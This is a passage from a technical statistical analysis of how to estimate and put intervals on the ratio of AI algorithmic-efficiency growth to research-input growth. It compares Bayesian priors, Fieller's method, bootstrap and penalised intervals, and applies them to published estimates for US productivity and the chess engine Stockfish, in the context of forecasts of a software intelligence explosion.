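### Uncertainty about what to measure

In AI, those doubts are often larger than the sampling error. Eth and Davidson collect efficiency doubling times from several fields. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months for training image-recognition systems and 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota. The corresponding growth rates, 0.52 and 10.1 a year, differ by a factor of nearly 20. By comparison, the 95% interval for the doubling time in training language models is 5 to 14 months, a factor of 2.8.

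The choice remains difficult even for language models alone. Eth and Davidson give a doubling time of about 8 months for training efficiency, which leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Their figure for the cost of running the models is 3.6 months, which includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They choose a value between the two, 6 months, and use it for both. A distribution that spans both figures can represent the uncertainty in that choice, which a standard error does not cover.

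The denominator, g_R, is no easier to choose. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists several candidates. OpenAI's staff has grown at 0.85 a year in log units, and research and engineering staff across the sector at about 0.21. If compute for experiments counts as a research input, the figure is about 1.15. With g_A at 0.92, these rates give an r of 1.1, 4.4 and 0.8, respectively. With more precise measurements of each growth rate, an analyst would still have to choose which one to use.

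Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Until the companies do, any value of g_R involves judgement, and the case for a prior is that it makes the judgement visible.

### Updating a wide prior on one growth rate

Erdil and colleagues fit the law of motion directly to chess and US productivity data, but for four other fields they have only one average rate of progress each. The figure for SAT solvers is inferred from a statement in one paper's abstract, that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and the classic two-year doubling time for hardware. It has no standard error and no data to resample, so the delta method, Fieller's method and the bootstrap can't be used.

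Bayes' rule can still use such a figure. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution for the unknown parameters before seeing the data. Multiplying it by the *likelihood*, the probability of the data for each set of parameters, and rescaling the result to total 1 gives the *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the data. To get a likelihood, Erdil and colleagues add random shocks to the law of motion:

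dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

Here dW is a normally distributed shock and σ sets its size. Without shocks, each set of parameters would allow only one exact amount of progress.

For both λ and β, the prior is a *half-Cauchy* distribution, the positive half of the Cauchy curve. Its median is 1, and 90% of its probability lies between 0.078 and 12.7. The reciprocal of a half-Cauchy variable has the same distribution, so the prior for r = λ/β is symmetric around 1 on a log scale. Its density is

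(4/π²) × ln x / (x² − 1)

and its central 90% range is 0.027 to 37.5. Before seeing any data, then, the analyst considers acceleration and slowdown equally likely and rules out very little. This prior has no finite mean, because its upper tail falls too slowly.

Erdil and colleagues then update the prior using a single observation of progress in each field. They measure research input by the number of authors in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

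| Field | Efficiency doubling time | Posterior median of r | 90% range | Ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

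(Reinforcement learning trains systems by trial and error, and its figure measures how little experience they need. Linear programming is a standard method for finding the best plan under constraints.)

The upper end of the prior range is about 1,400 times the lower end. After one observation, that factor falls to between 3 and 13. Only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1, but more than three-quarters of the posterior is above 1 for computer vision.

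The ranges are narrowest where efficiency doubled most often, probably because the starting point matters less after many doublings, so efficiency is closer to the balanced path on which the growth rates determine r. Computer vision went through about 13 doublings, SAT solvers about 10, reinforcement learning just over 4 and linear programming about 3. The separate exponents remain very uncertain even in computer vision, where the 90% ranges are 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and 0.22 to 4.05 for β.

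### The time-scale prior

These results depend heavily on what speed of progress the analyst treats as normal. The exponents are pure numbers, so a prior centred on 1 makes sense for them. But the constant θ depends on the units of time, efficiency and research, so the analyst has to choose a normal speed before choosing a prior for it. Erdil and colleagues set the normal initial growth rate of efficiency to r times g_R, its value under balanced growth.

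They warn that this matters a great deal with only one observation. If efficiency grew much more slowly than the assumed normal rate, the update tends to count part of the shortfall as diminishing returns and lower r. All four posterior medians are below the ratio estimates, by 1% for computer vision and 29% for linear programming. The prior on r may also contribute, since its median of 1 is below all four ratio estimates.

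The choice also makes balanced growth the typical outcome under the prior. The close match between the posterior median and the ratio estimate for computer vision is weak evidence that dividing growth rates works. Both calculations rely on balanced growth, and a single observation cannot test that assumption.

For unfamiliar fields, Erdil and colleagues recommend wide priors, partly to avoid counting evidence twice. An analyst who narrows the prior because AI progress has looked fast, and then updates on that same progress, ends up too confident. They also say their posterior ranges understate the uncertainty, because they leave out the chance that the law of motion is wrong. They still prefer this approach to the plain ratio, which relies on the same law and gives no range.

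### Simulating from published estimates

A simpler approach skips the law's exponents and puts distributions directly on the growth rates. Tadepalli does this in a model where lasting acceleration, with compute and human staff held fixed, requires AI systems to take over research tasks fast enough and their running efficiency to improve fast enough. The efficiency condition is that g_A/g_R exceeds 1, with g_A ideally measured by how quickly the compute needed to run a model at fixed performance falls.

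He builds the distribution for g_A from four sources:

| What the source measures | Growth rate per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed test score, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Compute to pretrain language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Gains from innovations that help equally at every scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

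Tadepalli gives g_A a lognormal distribution whose median is the weighted average, 0.92, and whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.40, so the 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02. For g_R he uses a log-uniform distribution from 0.64 to 1.15, which makes every value of ln g_R in that range equally likely. Its centre, 0.86, is the growth of staff at leading AI laboratories. The upper end adds compute for experiments. The lower end mirrors the upper end on a log scale and has no source of its own.

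He then draws the inputs independently 200,000 times. The median of g_A/g_R is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, the 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52, and 56% of the draws are above 1.

The interval is symmetric in logs, with each end a factor of about 2.4 from the median, which makes the 56% easy to check. Its log width is ln(2.52/0.45) = 1.72. For a lognormal, that width is 2 × 1.96 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.44. The threshold of 1 is ln 1.07 = 0.068 below the median in logs, or 0.15 standard deviations, and a normal curve has 56% of its area above that point.

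The log version of the delta method gives almost the same interval without simulation. The standard deviations of ln g_A and ln g_R are 0.40 and 0.17, so the standard deviation of ln r is √(0.40² + 0.17²) = 0.43, and the interval is 0.46 to 2.50. About 85% of the variance of ln r comes from g_A.

Simulation is more useful for questions that have no simple formula. Both of Tadepalli's conditions hold in 49% of draws. He calculates that learning g_A exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether they both hold, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together.

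### When the sources disagree

The weak point is how the spread of 0.40 was chosen. Tadepalli calculates a spread from each source's confidence interval and averages the four. (The fourth source reports no interval, so he uses the one from the pretraining estimate.) This average captures the typical uncertainty within a source's estimate, but not the differences between the estimates. One source supports a rate of 0.09, which is nearly six standard deviations below the median on a log scale, so the simulation almost never draws a value that low.

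An analyst could instead pick a source at random for each draw, using the same weights, and then draw from that source's distribution. With Tadepalli's inputs, this widens the 95% interval for r from 0.45–2.52 to about 0.07–3.1. The share of draws above 1 stays almost the same, at 57%, because the new low draws roughly offset the extra weight on the highest source.

Giving 0.09 a weight of one-sixth is debatable, because its source leaves out every gain that depends on scale, and those gains account for most of the progress it studied. The analyst should drop the figure if it measures the wrong thing, but if it might measure the right thing, the interval should include it. Averaging the spreads keeps the figure in the calculation but produces an interval that excludes it.

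The data also cover different periods. The running-cost data run from April 2024 to November 2025, the other three sources cover about a decade from 2012, and the staff figures mostly cover the years since late 2022. Tadepalli acknowledges the mismatch, but the input distributions don't account for it.

### A median built from judgements

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts a distribution on r itself instead of dividing draws, so a near-zero denominator cannot distort the result. The paper starts from the computer vision estimate and adjusts it for the point when AI systems take over AI research.

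| Adjustment | Reason | Basis | r after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Better training also makes models more capable | Between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Models also improve after pretraining | Judgement | 4 |
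| × 0.75 | Compute for experiments stops growing | Judgement | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | OpenAI's 16-month doubling time in place of Epoch AI's 9 months | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | Assumes that software can still improve by a factor of 10 billion | 1.2 |

Forethought then uses a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. The paper does not derive the factor of three from the uncertainty of the individual steps. Five independent adjustments would give a 95% range of roughly this width if each had a standard error of 25% and the starting value of 1.4 were exact. With standard errors of 40%, the factor would be nearly six.

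Single judgements have a large effect on the answer. Without the last adjustment, the median is 1.7 and 74% of the distribution is above 1. Forethought uses that version in a variant that models the gradual automation of research before 2030. With the last adjustment but without the factor of 1.45 for progress after pretraining, the median is about 0.83 and only 41% of the distribution is above 1. The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserve little confidence. But anyone who disagrees with a step can replace it and recompute the result, which is hard to do when the judgement is hidden in the choice of data.

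### How the distribution sets the upper limit

The weak variant, where g_R is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.45, shows how much a prior can contribute.

| Assumption about the growth rates | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|
| No prior (Fieller set, positive values only) | Above 0.46 |
| Normal, with g_R cut off at zero | 0.45 to 9.5 |
| Both lognormal | 0.40 to 3.9 |
| g_A normal, prior for g_R log-uniform from 0.64 to 1.15 | 0.56 to 2.0 |

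(The lognormals have the estimates as medians and the same coefficients of variation as in the worked example.)

The lower limits are all similar because they depend on how large g_R could be, which the data largely determine. The upper limits depend on how often g_R is close to zero, which depends mainly on the assumed distribution. The cut-off normal puts g_R below 0.1 in about 1 draw in 43, and the lognormal in about 1 in 27,000. Both are consistent with research inputs having grown, and the estimates give no reason to prefer the lognormal's much stronger assumption. In the last row, the data hardly affect g_R because its standard error is almost as large as the whole range of the prior.

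The lognormal is popular because it makes all the moments of r finite. If both growth rates are lognormal, ln r is a difference of two normal variables, so r is lognormal too. Its mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of ln r. In the weak variant that is 1.48. With the cut-off normal, the mean of r is still infinite. An analyst who switches from the cut-off normal to the lognormal to stop the simulated average from jumping around removes the instability by assumption. The data seldom justify the switch, but outside evidence might, such as staff records showing that research grew by at least 20% a year.

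### Why 56% of draws is not coverage

The middle 95% of a posterior is a *credible interval*. Given the prior, the model and the data, r has a 95% probability of lying inside it. The 95% of a confidence interval is the procedure's coverage, the share of repeated samples in which its interval would contain the true r. Tadepalli's 56% describes r with the published figures held fixed, so it is not a coverage rate.

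The two kinds of interval can be numerically identical. If the analyst treats all values of g_A and g_R as equally likely beforehand, the posterior draws in the main example come from normal curves centred on the estimates. The middle 95% of the resulting ratios runs from 0.58 to 2.71, the same as Fieller's interval. About 73% of the ratios are above 1, although the test of r = 1 could not reject that value, with a statistic of only 0.62. These results agree because 73% is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of 0.62. By the same calculation, Tadepalli's 56% corresponds to a test statistic of about 0.15, which means the estimate is almost exactly at the threshold.

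If an informative prior is wrong, coverage can be very poor. Suppose an analyst of the weak variant assumes that g_R is between 0.64 and 1.15, but the true value is 0.3 and the true r is 3.3. The resulting interval would contain r in fewer than 1% of samples, while Fieller's set would still contain it in 95%.

Bayesians can fairly reply that the failure above comes from a wrong prior, and that a confidence interval also fails if its assumptions about the errors are wrong. If the true growth rates varied from case to case as the prior describes, 95% credible intervals would contain r in exactly 95% of cases. Bayesians add that machine learning has only one history, and that a forecaster wants the probability that r exceeds 1 given that history. A guarantee about repeated samples does not give that probability. For example, a Fieller set that covers the whole line certainly contains r, yet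 its stated confidence is still 95%.

That defence is stronger for a prior that describes real knowledge than for one that spans the literature. Tadepalli says that the 49% of draws in which both conditions hold is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the distributions to cover the published evidence. The same must be true of the 56%. A Bayesian would respond by repeating the calculation with other reasonable priors. Keeping Tadepalli's distribution for g_A and fixing g_R at 1.15, the value that includes compute for experiments, puts 29% of draws above 1. Fixing g_R at 0.21, the growth of staff across the sector, puts nearly all of them above 1.

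## Whether an interval for r must be finite

Without a prior, the data in the weak variant support a lower limit for r of 0.46 but no upper limit. Statisticians disagree about whether a confidence procedure should ever return an unbounded interval.

Critics consider an infinite interval useless because a forecaster learns nothing from it about how large r might be. Ratsimalahelo objects more specifically that the ratio only makes sense if the denominator is not zero, and that Fieller's method doesn't account for this, so its confidence sets may be wider than necessary.

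Defenders of unbounded intervals reply that if the data give no upper limit, the interval shouldn't have one either. Dufour, Flachaire and colleagues (2018), in *Identification-robust methods for comparing inequality with an application to economic convergence*, call unbounded intervals an attractive feature of Fieller's method. They studied changes in income inequality, using an index that is itself a ratio. For countries outside the OECD, the delta method found no significant change. The Fieller-type set was unbounded, so the data were compatible with enormous changes as well as with none. Anyone who saw only the delta interval might have concluded that inequality was stable. Fieller's method can also detect changes that the delta method misses, as it did with a significant fall in inequality across US states between 1946 and 2016.

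### No procedure is both finite and valid

Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved a theorem that supports the defenders in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*. For a class of problems, no confidence interval has both a finite average length and a confidence level above zero. The *confidence level* is the lowest coverage over all the true values the model allows. Koschat independently proved a similar result for the ratio of two normal means. Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the theorem to a much wider range of models. For r, the theorem means that if the true g_R could be arbitrarily close to zero, any procedure that always returns a finite interval has a confidence level of zero.

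Suppose that g_A is 1.0 and that an analyst's procedure always returns a finite interval. If the true g_R were exactly zero, the upper limits would vary from sample to sample, but all of them would be finite, so only 1% would exceed some large enough number, say 1,000. Now suppose that the true g_R is one-millionth, so that r is a million. The data would look almost exactly as they would if g_R were zero, so still only about 1% of the upper limits would exceed 1,000, and at most about 1% of the intervals would contain r. The same argument works for 0.1% or any smaller share, so the procedure's lowest coverage is zero.

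It doesn't matter how the analyst computes the interval. Dufour points out that corrected standard errors, Edgeworth expansions and the bootstrap all fail if they always give finite intervals. Assuming that g_R is not exactly zero doesn't help, because the problem also arises when g_R is very small. A larger sample doesn't help either, as Hwang and Liu (1992) emphasise for a related class of models in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*. More data reduce the standard error of g_R, but the problem returns if g_R is even smaller.

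Dufour also proves that a valid procedure must sometimes return an unbounded set even when the denominator is strong. Fieller's method returns one in about 2% of samples in the main example, 57% in the weak variant and 95% if the true g_R is zero.

Tsao (1998) shows that reporting the Fieller set only when it is finite is not justified, because under some conditions the lowest coverage among the finite sets is zero. Suppose the standard errors are those of the weak variant but the true g_R is 0.1, so that r is 10. About 6% of the Fieller sets are then finite, and only about 29% of those contain r. In this case, a set is finite only when the estimate of g_R is much too far from zero, which makes the estimated ratio too small or negative.

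However, the theorem is about the worst case, so a finite interval can still have good coverage at plausible values of g_R for AI research.

### Weak instruments

Economists face the same problem when they use *instrumental variables*. Suppose researchers want to know how much cholesterol affects heart disease, but people with high cholesterol differ from other people in many other ways. A genetic variant can serve as an instrument if it raises cholesterol and affects heart disease only through cholesterol. Dividing the variant's effect on heart disease by its effect on cholesterol gives the effect of cholesterol on heart disease. If the variant barely changes cholesterol, the instrument is weak and the denominator is close to zero.

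Dufour's theorem implies that the usual intervals for such estimates, which extend a multiple of the standard error on either side, have a confidence level of zero. Dufour recommends an older test by Anderson and Rubin. For each candidate value of the effect, the researcher subtracts that value times cholesterol from the measure of heart disease, then tests whether the variant still predicts the remainder, which it should not do if the value is correct. The confidence set consists of the values that the test does not reject. If the errors are normal, its coverage is exact however weak an instrument the variant is.

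With one instrument, this is essentially Fieller's method, which subtracts ρ times g_R from g_A and tests whether the difference is zero. *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization*, which covers studies that use genetic variants as instruments, also notes that Fieller's intervals may be preferable to those from the normal approximation when the instrument is weak.

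With several instruments, the Anderson–Rubin set can be empty, meaning that no single effect fits all of them. Dufour interprets this as evidence against the model. The Fieller set for r always contains the ratio estimate, so it is never empty and cannot provide such evidence. But an analyst with growth rates from several periods could test each candidate r against all of them jointly. An empty set would then be evidence that r had changed or that growth was not balanced.

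### Simulated coverage and width

Wang and colleagues also simulated the ratio of two regression slopes with weaker and stronger denominators than the one described earlier. The true ratio was again 1, and the bootstrap used 400 resamples per dataset. The table gives the coverage and median width of the 95% intervals for four of these designs.

| Distance of denominator from zero | Observations per slope | Symmetric interval (delta type) | Bootstrap | Fieller | Infinite Fieller sets |
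|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 standard errors | 18 | 88.6%, width 1.74 | 95.1%, width 5.41 | 96.1%, width 2.97 | 18.2% |
| 3.6 standard errors | 25 | 91.4%, width 1.51 | 95.6%, width 2.47 | 96.5%, width 2.11 | 7.1% |
| 4.8 standard errors | 25 | 92.2%, width 1.13 | 95.3%, width 1.40 | 95.9%, width 1.38 | 1.0% |
| 7.1 standard errors | 50 | 93.1%, width 0.79 | 95.4%, width 0.84 | 95.8%, width 0.86 | 0.0% |

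At 7 standard errors, the choice of method hardly matters. At 2.9, the delta-type interval is too narrow, and the bootstrap gets its coverage from intervals that are typically almost twice as wide as Fieller's. (These bootstrap intervals seem to be the symmetric kind based on a standard error, since their widths at different confidence levels are proportional to the normal multiples.)

The method that Wang and colleagues recommend is in effect a percentile interval, calculated by numerical integration instead of simulation. At 2.9 standard errors, it covered the true ratio in 96.6% of samples, with a median width of 3.05. These results are almost the same as for Fieller's method, and the interval was always finite. However, a tenth of the intervals were at least 25.9 wide, although the true ratio was 1. For a forecaster, an upper limit of 25 is hardly more useful than no limit. The intervals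 tended to be longer when Fieller's sets were infinite, sometimes much longer.

All of these denominators are stronger than the one in the weak variant, which is only 1.8 standard errors from zero.

### Penalising small denominators

The *penalised Fieller method* was designed for weak denominators. Geneticists use it in *BEXCIS*, a paper on how women's cells switch off one of their two X chromosomes. Instead of the usual estimate of the denominator, the method takes the value of g that maximises

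−(g_R − g)²/(2s_R²) + λ ln|g|

where g_R is the original estimate. The first term favours values close to that estimate. The second is a penalty that falls to minus infinity as g approaches zero, and λ sets its strength. If the original estimate is positive, the penalised estimate is

g_R/2 + √(g_R²/4 + λs_R²)

The method then adjusts the numerator to offset most of the bias this causes, recalculates the variances and covariance, and solves Fieller's quadratic. A little algebra shows that the resulting interval is finite if

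g_R² + 4λs_R² > z²s_R²

With λ = 0, this condition is Fieller's, which requires the estimate of g_R to be more than z standard errors from zero. With λ = z²/4, or 0.96 for a 95% interval, the condition holds for every estimate except exactly zero. *Gene-Based Methods for Estimating the Degree of the Skewness*, another paper on X chromosomes, uses λ = z²/4.

The penalty makes little difference when the denominator is strong. In the main example, the penalized interval is 0.56 to 2.59, compared with 0.58 to 2.71 for Fieller's method. In the weak variant, the penalty raises the estimate of g_R from 0.80 to 1.00, and the adjustment raises the numerator from 1.00 to 1.20. The penalized interval is then 0.38 to 5.9. Its upper limit comes from the penalty rather than the data, and doubling λ would lower it to 3.7.

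By the theorem, this interval must have poor coverage for some values of g_R. The next table shows how quickly coverage falls when g_A is 1.0, using the weak variant's standard errors. Fieller's interval has 95% coverage in every row.

| True g_R | True r | Delta method | Percentile bootstrap | Penalised Fieller | Unbounded Fieller sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 89% | 97.5% | 93% | 57% |
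| 0.3 | 3.3 | 74% | 96% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 49% | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 16% | 0% | 23% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 5% | 0% | 9% | 95% |

As r grows, the percentile bootstrap at first performs better than the other methods, but eventually its interval almost never includes the true value. The interval includes an r of 100 only if at least 2.5% of the resampled ratios exceed 100, which almost never happens when the standard error of g_R is 0.45.

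When the three finite methods miss the true r, their intervals nearly always lie entirely below it. An analyst who insists on a finite interval therefore risks underestimating r, which is the less cautious error in a forecast of acceleration. The penalised method also does poorly when the estimate of g_R is negative, because the penalty pushes that estimate further from zero and the interval then contains mostly negative values of r.

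The log version of the delta method can err in the opposite direction. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues tested it with four observations in each group, a noisy numerator and an almost exact denominator. Each error rate should have been 5%, but the interval was too high in 6.1% of samples and too low in 3.5%.

### Excluding impossible values

Ratsimalahelo is right that Fieller's method doesn't use everything the analyst knows. But dropping the negative values of r doesn't give the interval an upper limit, because a positive g_R can still be arbitrarily close to zero.

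A valid interval for r could always be finite if r had a known maximum, but the definition of r doesn't imply one. The quantity that the geneticists estimate can only be between 0 and 2, so *Gene-Based Methods* cuts the estimate off at those values. Cutting the interval off at the same limits keeps it finite without losing coverage, because the true value can't lie outside them. The interval may still contain little information, since Dufour proves that when the denominator is zero, a valid 95% set must span the whole possible range in at least 90% of samples.

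A Bayesian credible interval is finite too, and *On some problems of Bayesian region construction with guaranteed coverages* presents a Bayesian approach as a way to avoid what it calls improper regions. The theorem still applies to the coverage of such an interval if g_R can be arbitrarily small. A Bayesian can accept that because the prior assigns low probability to very small values of g_R, so the disagreement is about whether that prior is justified.

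### A floor under research growth

The theorem no longer applies if g_R is certain to exceed some positive floor. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues make a similar argument, saying that researchers usually compare averages by their ratio when the data are positive. For normal data, they take this to mean that the mean is at least three standard deviations from zero, and they simulate only such cases. This is reasonable for many laboratory measurements, but applying it to AI research would require separate evidence that the growth rate is far enough from zero.

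A floor doesn't automatically make the usual intervals accurate. With a floor of 0.3 and the weak variant's standard errors, the delta method's coverage could still be as low as 74%. But the analyst can use the floor to construct a finite interval that is valid. The lower limit comes from Fieller's method, and the upper limit is

(g_A + 1.96 s_A) / floor

This upper limit is below the true r only if the true g_A is more than 1.96 standard errors above its estimate, which happens in 2.5% of samples. The lower limit is above the true r in another 2.5%, so coverage is at least 95% for every g_R above the floor.

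In the weak variant, the numerator's upper limit is 1.49. A floor of 0.2 on the denominator gives an interval for r of 0.46 to 7.5, and a floor of 0.4 gives 0.46 to 3.7. Halving the floor doubles the upper limit, so the evidence for the floor matters as much as the data on efficiency. Establishing that r exceeds 1 doesn't require a floor, because it depends only on the lower limit.

The floor must come from evidence other than the noisy estimate of g_R. An analyst who argues that g_R must be well above zero because its estimate is 0.8 is using the same data twice. The floor must also apply to the same measure of research as g_R. Payroll records might prove that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew by at least 50% a year, but that would not be a floor for the whole sector, where staff numbers may have grown much more slowly.

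It is easier to establish a floor for g_R than to measure it precisely. If g_R is the spending-weighted average that Cunningham and colleagues use, and no input shrank, a minimum spending share and a minimum growth rate for one input are enough to set a floor. For example, if compute for experiments received at least 40% of spending and grew by at least 0.5 a year in log units, then g_R was at least 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. AI companies could confirm these minimums without publishing their exact budgets.

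## What published estimates show about the choice of interval and about the ratio itself

Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law of motion to two long datasets, US productivity and the chess program Stockfish. The two fits are a good test of the intervals because the denominator is small relative to its standard error in one and large in the other. In both cases they estimated λ and β separately and divided λ by β, so the denominator is β rather than g_R, but the statistics of the ratio are the same. They also report average growth rates, so the ratio of growth rates can be compared with the result of a full fit.

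| | US productivity | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| λ (standard error) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.392 (0.079) |
| β (standard error) | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.476 (0.066) |
| Distance of β from zero | 2.2 standard errors | 7.2 standard errors |
| Fitted r | 0.245 | 0.825 |
| Bootstrap standard error of r | 17.4 | 0.15 |
| Yearly growth of efficiency and research | 1.41% and 5.15% | 55% and 23% |
| Ratio estimate | 0.27 | 2.4 |

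### A weak denominator: US productivity

The US data come from Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors and cover 1948 to 2014. Efficiency is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The research input is the number of researchers, which they inferred by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of male graduates.

The bootstrap standard error of 17.4 would give an interval for r from about −34 to 34. A single ratio of 174 among the 100 runs is enough to produce a standard error that large, and it requires only that β land within about 0.002 of zero. The true standard error is infinite. Erdil and colleagues noticed that the troublesome runs all had a negative λ. When they kept only the runs with λ above zero, the standard error fell to 0.056 and the median r was 0.251.

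The delta method and Fieller's method both require the correlation between the errors in λ and β, which Erdil and colleagues do not report. Putting a correlation of 0.95 into the delta method reproduces their 0.056. A value that high is also to be expected for an independent reason: in an ordinary linear regression, the errors in the two exponents would have the same correlation as the logarithms of productivity and research, which is 0.974 in these data. The intervals in the next table are therefore reconstructions that assume a correlation of 0.95 and normal errors.

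| Method | Reconstructed 95% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Delta method on ln r | 0.16 to 0.38 |
| Fieller | −0.46 to 0.34 |
| Percentile bootstrap, all draws | About −0.1 to 0.36 |
| Percentile bootstrap, only draws with λ above zero | About 0.07 to 0.34 |

The methods give nearly the same upper limit but lead to different conclusions about whether r could be zero, and the delta method's conclusion is wrong. It puts r 4.4 standard errors above zero. But r is zero exactly when λ is zero, and λ is only 1.6 standard errors above zero, so the data can't exclude r = 0. Fieller's method is consistent because its test of r = 0 is the test of λ = 0.

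This conclusion doesn't depend on the assumed correlation, which drops out of Fieller's test when the ratio being tested is zero. The Fieller interval would be −0.38 to 0.42 with a correlation of 0.90, and −0.50 to 0.31 with a correlation of 0.974. In a separate test, Erdil and colleagues compared how well the law fits with and without an effect of research, and got a p-value of 0.13, too high to reject λ = 0.

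The long tail is on the lower side here, rather than the upper side as in the worked example, because of the high correlation. If the true β were 8, the most likely λ would be about 2.1 and r would be 0.27. If β were 3, λ would be about 0.58 and r would be 0.19, and if β were 1.5, r would be below 0.08. As both exponents shrink, λ reaches zero before β does, so r falls to zero too. Erdil and colleagues also found a heavier left tail in the retained values of r from their bootstrap.

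The Fieller set is also only barely bounded at the 95% confidence level. At 97%, the test would no longer reject β = 0, and the set would have no finite limits.

### Whether dropping the negative runs is legitimate

A negative λ would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Erdil and colleagues call that unrealistic, and few people would disagree. An analyst who is sure that r isn't negative can cut the Fieller interval off at zero, leaving 0 to 0.34, without reducing its coverage.

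Dropping bootstrap runs is different because it changes the spread of the remaining values. If errors are normal and the estimate of λ is 1.6 standard errors above zero, about 5% of the draws should be negative, and 6 of the 100 runs were. Those runs are the far end of a tail that also contains small positive values of λ. If an analyst discards them and reports r ± 1.96 × 0.056, the lower limit is 0.14, even though neither the data nor the knowledge that λ is positive rules out an r of 0.05.

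Using a percentile interval to show that research matters at all raises a worse problem. When β is positive, every retained run has a positive r, so the interval from those runs always lies above zero, even if the research series has no connection with productivity.

The figure of 0.056 is reasonable as a conditional statement, which is how Erdil and colleagues label it. If λ is well above zero, r is probably near 0.25. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research influences productivity, and that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons.

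An analyst with such reasons could state them as a value for λ, as Bloom and his co-authors did when they set it to 1. In the reconstruction, fixing λ at 1 gives a β of about 4.5 with a standard error of 0.78, so the denominator is 5.7 standard errors from zero. The interval for r becomes 0.17 to 0.34, and the choice of method for computing it no longer matters much. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption, which a reader can see and reject.

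### A strong denominator: Stockfish

For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues measured efficiency by converting gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into equivalent gains in computing speed. About 99 Elo points count as one doubling of speed. They measured research input as the number of tests of proposed changes that the developers' platform completes each day.

The reported standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.48. With that correlation, the delta method gives an interval for r of 0.53 to 1.12, Fieller's method gives 0.54 to 1.15, and the delta method on ln r gives 0.58 to 1.18. Tadepalli also lists 0.53 to 1.12 in his comparison of published estimates, which he calculated from the standard error using a normal approximation. The choice of interval hardly matters here because the ratio's denominator is 7.2 standard errors from zero.

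All three intervals include 1. The direct test of λ = β gives a statistic of −1.12, well short in magnitude of the 1.96 needed to reject r = 1. Rejecting it would take about three times as much data of the same kind if the estimates stayed the same. Epoch AI describes the result as weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, and gives it more weight than the estimates for other software fields because the chess data are the best available.

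The standard errors may be too small, though. With an estimate of 0.392 and a standard error of 0.079, λ is 5 standard errors from zero, which would normally mean a p-value below one in a million. Erdil and colleagues' likelihood-ratio test of the hypothesis that λ is zero gave a p-value of 0.004, which corresponds to only 2.9 standard errors. The two tests can differ without either being wrong, because a bootstrap standard error describes the spread near the estimate, and zero is far from the estimate. But if the standard error of λ were 0.136, as the likelihood-ratio test implies, the delta interval for r would widen to about 0.33 to 1.32. For US productivity, the two tests roughly agree.

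Erdil and colleagues also tested how well the fitted law predicts data it hasn't seen. They fitted it to the first 80% of the record, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero. The version with λ free made the remaining 20% about 16 times as likely as the other version did, which favours an effect of research, but not overwhelmingly. They chose the split so that the training data included the neural-network jump of 2020. Without that jump, both versions underestimated how large such surprises can be, and the comparison depended mostly on which version underestimated them less.

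Some sources of uncertainty are not reflected in any of the intervals. Erdil and colleagues report that seemingly small changes in how random shocks enter the law substantially change λ, β and r. They also could not correct for reverse causation. If developers run more tests when improvements are coming easily, effort and progress will rise together even if the effort contributes little to the progress. An instrumental variable for testing effort would help, but they could not find a convincing one.

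### Why dividing growth rates fails for chess

Dividing Stockfish's growth rates gives 0.55/0.23 = 2.4, almost three times the fitted 0.825. If the published figures are percentage growth, the logarithmic rates give 2.1, still far too high. For US productivity, the same division gives 0.27, close to the fitted 0.245. Both results follow from the law of motion.

The derivation of r = g_A/g_R assumed that g_A is constant. Without that assumption, differentiating the logarithm of the law gives

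(1/g_A) dg_A/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

The left side is the proportional rate at which efficiency growth is itself speeding up or slowing down. Call the rate of slowdown s, so that the left side is −s. Dividing by β g_R and rearranging gives

g_A/g_R = r + s/(β g_R)

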